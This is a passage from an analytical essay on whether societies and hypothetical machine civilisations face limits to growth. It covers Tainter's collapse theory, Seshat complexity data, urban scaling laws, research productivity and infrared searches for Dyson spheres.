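In Tainter's view, a society cannot stop at the best level of complexity, because new problems keep arising. It spends more and more to keep things as they are, and uses up its reserves. A drought or invasion that it would once have survived can then destroy it. Provinces and taxpayers may also find that they would be better off alone. Tainter defines collapse as the loss of much of a society's established complexity within a few decades.

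Rome is his main example. Its early conquests more than paid for themselves. In 167 BC the Romans seized the Macedonian treasury and stopped taxing themselves, and the annexation of Pergamon in 130 BC doubled the state budget. Once the empire stopped expanding, it had no new loot but still had to pay for an army of 25 legions and free wheat for about 200,000 families, among other costs. From AD 64, Nero and later emperors put less silver in each coin so they could mint more. When Trajan tried conquest again around AD 100, the loot apparently did not even cover the cost of the campaigns.

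Tainter has better figures for modern societies. The United States spent 3.3 per cent of its national product on health care in 1930, when life expectancy was 59.7 years, and 10.5 per cent in 1982, when it was 74.5 years. Life expectancy per percentage point of spending therefore fell from about 18 years to about 7.

These figures do not establish diminishing returns, however. People would live for some decades with no health care at all, so the ratio of life expectancy to health spending falls as spending rises, even if every extra percentage point adds the same number of years. A straight line that starts at 53 years and rises by two years per point fits the figures for both dates. Showing diminishing returns would require evidence that later points added fewer years than earlier ones.

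The ancient cases are even harder to check. Tainter acknowledges that they are impossible to test quantitatively because no collapsed ancient society kept the necessary records. Roman (2023) points out in *Theories and Models* that there are also many rival explanations, and Tainter reviews eleven kinds in his own book, from exhausted resources to bad luck. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had many of the same institutions as the western half but lasted until 1453, so diminishing returns cannot be the whole explanation.

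The theory also allows that a new source of energy or a major invention can raise returns again for a time, as coal did in England. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one can say of any society that survives that it found a new source in time.

Several of the burdens Tainter describes are specific to people. He cites Soviet figures from 1924 in which each of the first two years of school raised a worker's skill by 14.5 per cent, the third by 8 per cent, and each of the next three by 4 or 5 per cent. Human societies have to repeat this schooling in every generation, whereas artificial minds could learn something once and copy it. They might also need less persuading to stay loyal, though that depends on how alike their goals are.

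Other burdens on human societies would affect machines too. Machines would presumably mine the richest ores and try the easiest designs first, and they would face new problems for as long as they lasted. If the resources needed for coordination grew faster than their output, as in the upkeep model, their growth would eventually stop. They could still avoid collapse if they kept enough in reserve.

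### Whether complexity rises as a whole

Tainter treats complexity as a single quantity, which is reasonable only if its parts rise and fall together. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) tested this with Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological knowledge. They used records of 414 societies from 30 places around the world, at one-century intervals from the beginnings of farming to about 1900. They collected 51 variables for each society and combined them into nine scores: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money.

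All nine scores rose together. The correlations between pairs of scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A single weighted total of the nine accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between societies. Turchin and colleagues also left out one region at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. The predictions were very accurate for North America and poor for Southeast Asia, where they had only eight societies to predict.

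Human societies generally became more complex over time, but most places also went through declines, some severe. Societies that shrank often kept their writing and money, which may have helped them recover. Italy, for example, had writing and coins before Rome's rise and still had them after its fall.

A single score for a society's complexity can hide the order in which its parts developed. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data, which they describe as 414 records of 285 societies. They found that societies first grew mainly in size, then improved their writing, texts and money, and then grew mainly in size again. They suggest that a society can grow only so large before it needs better ways of handling information. The pattern was nearly universal in Europe, Asia and Africa but not in the Americas.

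The nine scores measure things that one would expect to increase together, so their high correlations are less surprising than they look. *The two types of society*, which sorted the societies into clusters, largely confirmed the earlier results, but it used variables from the same database.

About 3,700 of the 21,000 Seshat entries in the complexity study were missing, and small early societies were the hardest to describe. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values and found that their result held.

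The Seshat team's handling of missing data in another study caused a serious dispute. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, by Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, found that 490 of the 801 entries on such beliefs were unknown and that the analysis had counted all of them as absences. When Beheim's group left out the unknown entries, the order reversed. According to Retraction Watch, Whitehouse's group agreed that their findings were less robust than they had claimed. They retracted the paper, but in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* they say that correcting the errors does not significantly change its main findings.

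That dispute is about religion and does little to weaken the result on complexity. Where nobody could write, beliefs went unrecorded, but archaeologists can still find town walls and coins.

The links between the nine scores depend partly on human limits. A ruler can deal with only so many people and remember only so much, so a large state needs layers of officials and written records. Artificial minds would have records from the start. Copying them would also add members without adding roles, so size would be a much worse guide to complexity than it is in human societies. But if their numbers outgrew their means of coordination, they too might have to improve those means before growing further.

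### Rising energy use

Energy use has also risen through human history. Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity by energy use per unit mass, puts hunter-gatherers at about 4 watts per kilogram of human body, early farmers at about 10 and people today at about 50. He sees this as part of a much longer rise, from galaxies and stars through plants and animals.

Some very simple things score highly on Chaisson's measure. A burning 50-gram candle gives off about 80 watts, or 1,600 watts per kilogram, around a hundred times the figure for a brain. A society's score can also fall without the society becoming simpler. Energy use per person in Britain has dropped by roughly a third since 2000, partly because efficiency has improved and partly because other countries now make more of the goods Britain uses.

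Some of the historical rise in energy use reflects human needs, such as heated homes, cooked food and travel. Machines would still need energy to refine metals, move materials and correct errors, so a larger industry would generally use more. But there is no reason to expect their energy use per kilogram to keep rising, since slower, reversible computers could do more calculation with less energy.

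### Why larger cities produce more

Tainter expected returns to fall as societies grew more complex, but large cities seem to show the opposite. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes within the same country or region. They found that many quantities Y follow a power law,

Y = Y₀N^β,

where N is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much of Y. If β is above 1, it has more than twice as much.

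| Quantity | β | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | 2.23 times as many |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 2.17 times as much |
| Total electricity use, Germany | 1.07 | 2.10 times as much |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | 2.00 times as much |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |
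| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many |

Larger cities therefore need less road and cable per head and produce more wealth and inventions per head. People also walk faster in them. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the extra output to social contact, because people in a large city can meet and learn from more people. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) likewise explains the exponent for innovation with a model of the networks between a city's inhabitants.

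To see what this implies for growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city spends its output on two things, supporting its present members and adding new ones. This gives

dN/dt = aN^β − bN,

where a depends on how much the city produces and b on how much upkeep each member needs. Both are larger if new members are cheap to add.

When β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with output and the population levels off. When β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, one can solve the equation by substituting u = N^(1−β), which gets smaller as N gets larger. The equation becomes

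du/dt = (β − 1)(bu − a).

If the city starts out large enough for output to exceed upkeep, bu is less than a, so u falls. As it falls, the right-hand side becomes more negative, so u falls faster still and reaches zero at a definite time:

t_c = −ln(1 − (b/a)N₀^(1−β)) / (b(β − 1)),

where N₀ is the starting population. At that moment N is infinite. A city too small to cover its upkeep shrinks instead.

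The reason is easier to see if upkeep is negligible. With β = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes eight years, the next take four, two and one, and infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years. With β = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 20 years, the population becomes infinite after about 155 years.

No real city can do that, because it would run out of resources first. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that, to avoid a crisis, a city must make a major innovation that changes a or b and starts a new growth curve. But the time available falls roughly as 1/N^(β−1), so at β = 1.2 a city ten times as large has 37 per cent less time before its next crisis. They estimate that a city of a million people has a few decades.

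The power laws are much better established than this forecast. They come from comparing different cities at about the same date, which does not prove that one city would follow the same curve as it grew. Some of the advantage may also come from ambitious people moving to large cities, which does not increase the total number of such people. The equation also requires resources for growth to rise faster than population. Patents do not directly supply those resources, and petrol sales have an exponent of only 0.79, while household electricity use in Germany has one of 1.00.

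For machines, β could be higher or lower. People have to live near one another to meet often, and they exchange ideas slowly through speech and writing. Artificial minds could share whole memories, which might make each new member more useful. But if most members were copies that thought alike, adding more would bring few new ideas, and β for invention could be below 1. Savings on cables and roads come from geometry and shared use, so machines should make similar savings.

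### From cities to whole civilisations

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the same equation to entire planets. They suggest that the internet is turning humanity into one global city, with β above 1. Such a civilisation would need major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals. Eventually it would be unable to innovate in time, and a single late innovation would cause collapse, or "burnout". The civilisation could instead recognise the danger and put stability before growth, which they call a "homeostatic awakening". Either outcome would keep civilisations small enough to be hard to find.

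Wong and Bartlett mention three small-scale precedents for an awakening: the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the moratorium on whaling, and the fall in the number of nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. They acknowledge that their hypothesis has no evidence yet and depends on several large assumptions, including that a planet linked by computers behaves like a city.

That assumption looks weak. A city can import food, fuel and people from elsewhere, but a planet has to manage with its own materials and sunlight. Suppose that the supply of resources reaches a maximum, c, in the same units as aN^β. The equation then becomes

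dN/dt = c − bN,

and the population settles at c/b. A steady limit on energy therefore ends growth without causing a collapse. Collapse requires something more, such as dependence on a fuel that runs out, or damage that reduces the supply.

Human population growth does not fit the forecast either. It has fallen from about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s to less than 1 per cent now, although the world has become far more connected. People tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so higher output does not necessarily lead to a larger population.

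Wong and Bartlett also argue that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could in theory last forever if it met every deadline, because the intervals add up to an infinite time. Above 2 they add up to a finite time, and Wong and Bartlett think that interactions between artificial agents might raise β that high. But the threshold of 2 holds only if each cycle adds the same number of members. If the population doubles in each cycle, the total is finite for any β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a first interval of 50 years, the intervals then add up to less than 390 years.

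Machines might fit the equation better than people do. A machine society that wanted more members could turn extra output directly into processors and robots, without waiting the 20 years or so a person takes to grow up, so its crises could come much sooner. Faster thinking would help it find solutions, but it would still have to build and test them in the physical world. It could also decide to stop growing. That would be easier for a society with common goals than for one whose members competed, since any group that stopped alone would fall behind, as firms and states do now.

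### Whether ideas get harder to find

A civilisation that depends on innovation is in trouble if each innovation takes more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers needed to achieve it. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the fall in research productivity as 6.8 per cent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

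Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in their other cases, including crop yields and medicine. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that also found it outside the United States. Tainter had noticed something similar decades earlier. He cites figures showing that the number of industrial researchers in the United States grew 5.6-fold between 1930 and 1954, while companies obtained only 23 per cent more patents in the late 1950s than in the late 1930s.

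Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this way of counting makes progress look worse than it is. After about 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling added over 30 million times as many components to the same area as the first had. An eighteenfold increase in staff is small by comparison. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether one counts percentage or absolute gains, but steady exponential progress still took an ever larger workforce.

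Human societies have met the need for more research by training more researchers, which they cannot do indefinitely. A person takes over 20 years to raise and educate, and only some people become good scientists. A society of machines that could copy its best researcher would instead be limited by hardware and energy, so its research effort could grow as fast as its industry.

The chip figures can be used to estimate how much this might help. If 25 doublings raised the necessary workforce 18-fold, each doubling needed about 12 per cent more researchers than the last. A society that doubled its number of researchers every year could in theory achieve about six chip doublings a year. In practice, progress would be slower because chip components would soon approach the size of atoms, factories would take time to build and identical researchers would often have the same ideas.

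The extra effort would also stop growing once the society was using all the energy it could get. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take 12 per cent longer than the one before. If a technology could double a hundred more times, the last doubling would take about 100,000 times as long as the first. Progress would continue, but become extremely slow unless the society found new fields with easy ideas still to discover.

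## What searches for other civilisations have found

If other civilisations have grown much larger than humanity's, astronomers might be able to detect them. Searches for waste heat are a better test of growth than searches for radio messages, which work only if someone transmits. A civilisation that captures a star's light has to release that energy again, nearly all of it as heat unless it sends out powerful radio or laser beams.

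Collectors at 300 K glow most brightly in the mid-infrared, at about 10 micrometres, roughly 20 times the Sun's peak wavelength. If a swarm captured a tenth of the light of a Sun-like star and radiated it at 300 K, the star would look 10 per cent dimmer in visible light but about 60 times as bright at 12 micrometres. Most searches therefore look for extra infrared light rather than missing starlight.

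### Telling waste heat from dust

Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) point out that their model of a partial Dyson sphere is identical to the standard model of a thin disc of dust. Brightness measurements alone therefore cannot prove that a swarm is artificial.

Astronomers use several clues to tell a civilisation's waste heat from the glow of warm dust. Many kinds of dust leave features in the spectrum, such as those of silicates at 9.7 micrometres and silicon carbide at 11.3, while a swarm of solid collectors should have the smooth spectrum of a blackbody. Thick dust is most common around very young and dying stars, which astronomers can often recognise in other ways. In galaxies, dust reddens the light of glowing gas because it blocks blue light more than red, whereas waste heat can appear without reddening.

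Freeman Dyson, who proposed such searches in 1960, expected searchers to confuse natural objects with artificial ones. Wright quotes his later advice to call nothing artificial unless it looks "pathological in at least two independent modes of observation".

### Searches of stars and galaxies

The first thorough search for Dyson spheres used IRAS, a satellite that surveyed 96 per cent of the sky in 1983 and detected 250,000 infrared sources. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, looked for full or partial spheres at 100 to 600 K among the roughly 11,000 sources with usable spectra. The data could reveal a sphere with the Sun's luminosity within about 1,000 light years, a region that contains around a million Sun-like stars. Only a few ambiguous candidates remained, and the four best were probably distant red giants. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures*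 (2018) describes another series of searches, which found no nearly complete spheres around 545 Sun-like stars within 80 light years.

NASA's WISE satellite, launched in 2009, was about a thousand times as sensitive as IRAS. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used its data to look for civilisations that had spread across whole galaxies. None of the roughly 100,000 galaxies they examined turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could exceed 50 per cent, but ordinary galaxies full of dust and new stars can look the same. The search would not have detected a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

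Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, improved on this by modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together. They fitted measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared, so that any extra heat had to match the missing starlight. To test the method, they added artificial signals to real data and tried to recover them. In galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. They found no swarms in 129 galaxies.

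A search that finds no swarms still limits how common they can be. If a fraction 3/N of all galaxies had detectable swarms, a search of N galaxies would find none about 5 per cent of the time. For 129 galaxies, this rule gives an upper limit of 2.3 per cent. Curtis and colleagues put the limit at 2.6 per cent for swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight, because their method would miss a few of these. Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to a larger sample in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*.

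In the Milky Way, the Hephaistos project combines WISE data with distances from the European satellite Gaia. Its first paper, in 2022, counted the stars with extra infrared light in a sample of more than 100 million. In the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere. The true number could be zero, because dust and overlapping sources also produce extra infrared light.

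In the 2024 paper, Suazo and colleagues searched five million stars within 1,000 light years for individual candidates with swarms at 100 to 700 K that captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 320,000 stars had usable detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and around 11,000 of these matched one of the team's 220,745 models of stars with swarms. A neural network then removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed young stars, weak signals and blended images, leaving seven stars.

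### What happened to the seven candidates

All seven, labelled A to G, were M dwarfs, which are small, dim red stars. They gave off roughly 7 to 17 per cent of their light as infrared. Astronomers know of no mature M dwarfs with enough dust to explain this. But WISE's images are blurred over 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a galaxy far behind a star can look like part of it.

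Radio surveys soon showed sources near candidates A, B and G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion used networks of radio telescopes to examine the source near G. The source was a distant galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds from the star. Most of the infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres came from this galaxy.

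Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a second object about one arcsecond from each star. Spectra identified both objects as galaxies billions of light years from Earth. A swarm at the temperature the 2024 paper estimated would orbit within about one astronomical unit of its star. Seen from Earth, it would look less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, far too small for the telescope to separate from the star. Wherever the team could measure a star separately from the galaxy, the star had no significant extra infrared light.

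*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examines older images of the remaining candidates and of three that the project added later, H, I and J. The table combines all these results.

| Candidate | What astronomers found near the star | Case for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A radio source at almost the same position | Suggestive |
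| B | A radio source and a faint smudge, both in line with the infrared light | Strong |
| C | A probable galaxy in line with the infrared light | Strong |
| D and E | A galaxy about one arcsecond from each star | Confirmed |
| F and I | No likely source | None so far |
| G | An active galaxy over five arcseconds away | Confirmed |
| H and J | Faint objects not quite in line with the infrared light | Ambiguous |

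Candidates F and I are still unresolved, but weak. The older images had not shown a convincing explanation near D or E either.

Suazo and colleagues had expected background galaxies to explain only a small fraction of their candidates. They estimated that a given star had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of lying in front of a suitable galaxy, and they considered only the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections, which gives two or three coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this was a mistake, since some of those stars had infrared detections only because a galaxy lay behind them. Using all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. This is an overestimate, because the search would have rejected galaxies that also showed up in visible light, but a survey this large can easily include many rare coincidences.

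### Why the sky might look empty

These searches rule out only enormous energy use. A tenth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10^25 watts, two trillion times what humanity uses. A Type I civilisation around a Sun-like star would be roughly 200 million times too faint for the 2024 search to detect. Even an Earth-sized planet covered in machinery at 1,000 K would be about a million times too faint.

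One explanation for the lack of detections is that civilisations almost never arise. Griffith and colleagues cite the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that a spacefaring species could settle its whole galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. Most galaxies should then be either fully settled or empty, and the searches suggest that nearly all are empty.

Civilisations might instead arise often and stop growing. Upkeep might absorb all their output, they might fail to innovate in time, as Wong and Bartlett suggest, or travel between stars might be too difficult. Travel seems doubtful as an obstacle for any civilisation able to build a Dyson sphere. Griffith and colleagues note that humanity is a factor of about 10^17 short of surrounding the Sun with solar panels, but only a few thousand short of reaching the nearest star with a probe. If Hart is right, whatever stops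 growth must stop almost every civilisation, because a single exception could fill a galaxy. A law of physics could do that more easily than a shared preference for staying small.

Large civilisations might also exist at temperatures that searches have not properly covered. In *Slysh haloes*, Garrett (2026) argues that a civilisation devoted to computing would run its machines at 5 to 28 K, because erasing bits takes less energy at low temperatures. Around a Sun-like star, the machines would orbit at 100 to 3,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Searches for objects at 100 to 600 K would miss them, because they would give off all the energy they used at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. Garrett estimates that existing surveys of nearby stars could reveal as little as 10^20 watts of this heat, several hundred thousand times less than the minimum the 2024 search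 could detect around a Sun-like star.

Garrett accepts Wright's calculation that hot swarms do more computing per kilogram, but replies that energy may be scarcer than material for a long-lived civilisation. Nobody knows which shortage would matter more. There is some evidence against the most extreme version of the cold hypothesis. Curtis and colleagues describe a search in which the astronomer Brian Lacki checked about three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed at temperatures just above that of the cosmic background radiation. The search could not have detected a partly enclosed galaxy.

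Other civilisations might use less energy. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way to draw energy from a star's rotation. It would supply about 10^18 watts, 50,000 times what humanity uses, but at typical distances the waste heat would be far too faint for WISE to detect. A society of reversible computers could do a great deal of thinking with even less energy. Civilisations might also be dormant until the universe is colder, though Sandberg and colleagues expect that they would meanwhile suppress natural processes that waste resources. Astronomers could look for this suppression.

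### What an empty sky says about limits

Only some of these explanations involve a limit to growth. How strongly the failure to detect other civilisations supports such a limit depends on how common civilisations are, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose that either every civilisation eventually captures most of its galaxy's light, or some limit always stops it first, and that both possibilities start with a probability of 50 per cent. Let q be the fraction of galaxies where a civilisation arose early enough to have filled the galaxy by now. A search that would notice every full galaxy examines 100,000 and finds none. If there is a limit, this result was certain. If there is no limit, its probability was (1 − q)^100,000. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of a limit:

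1 / (1 + (1 − q)^100,000).

| Galaxies where a civilisation arose early enough | Chance of finding none if there is no limit | Probability of a limit after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10^-44 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.99 | 50.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.9999 | 50.0% |

If civilisations are common, the lack of any sign of them is overwhelming evidence that something stops them growing, but if they are very rare, it is almost no evidence of how far one could grow. Curtis and colleagues hope to extend their method to about ten million galaxies. If a search of that size could detect every full galaxy and also found none, the figure in the third row would rise to 73 per cent, but the figure in the last would still be only 50.2 per cent.

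Nobody knows q. Humanity's existence is little evidence of its value, because any species that asks about q must live on a planet where one evolved. Suppose that a limit is as likely as not, and that q is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion in either case. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the failure to find other civilisations practically rules out the one in which they are common and there is no limit. The probability of a limit rises to two-thirds, but so does the probability that civilisations are rare. If biologists later showed that civilisations are rare, the probability of a limit would fall back to about a half.

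The example also assumes that a fully grown civilisation would be visible. If it were cold or dormant, the search would find nothing whether or not it existed. Even strong evidence that civilisations stop growing would not show whether they have to stop or choose to.

Searches so far have tested only for energy use, not complexity, so they could all miss a small but complex society. Wright finds that a Dyson sphere's overall properties depend little on what its builders use the energy for. This makes searching easier, because astronomers do not have to guess the builders' purposes, but they could also learn very little about the society inside from the sphere's heat.
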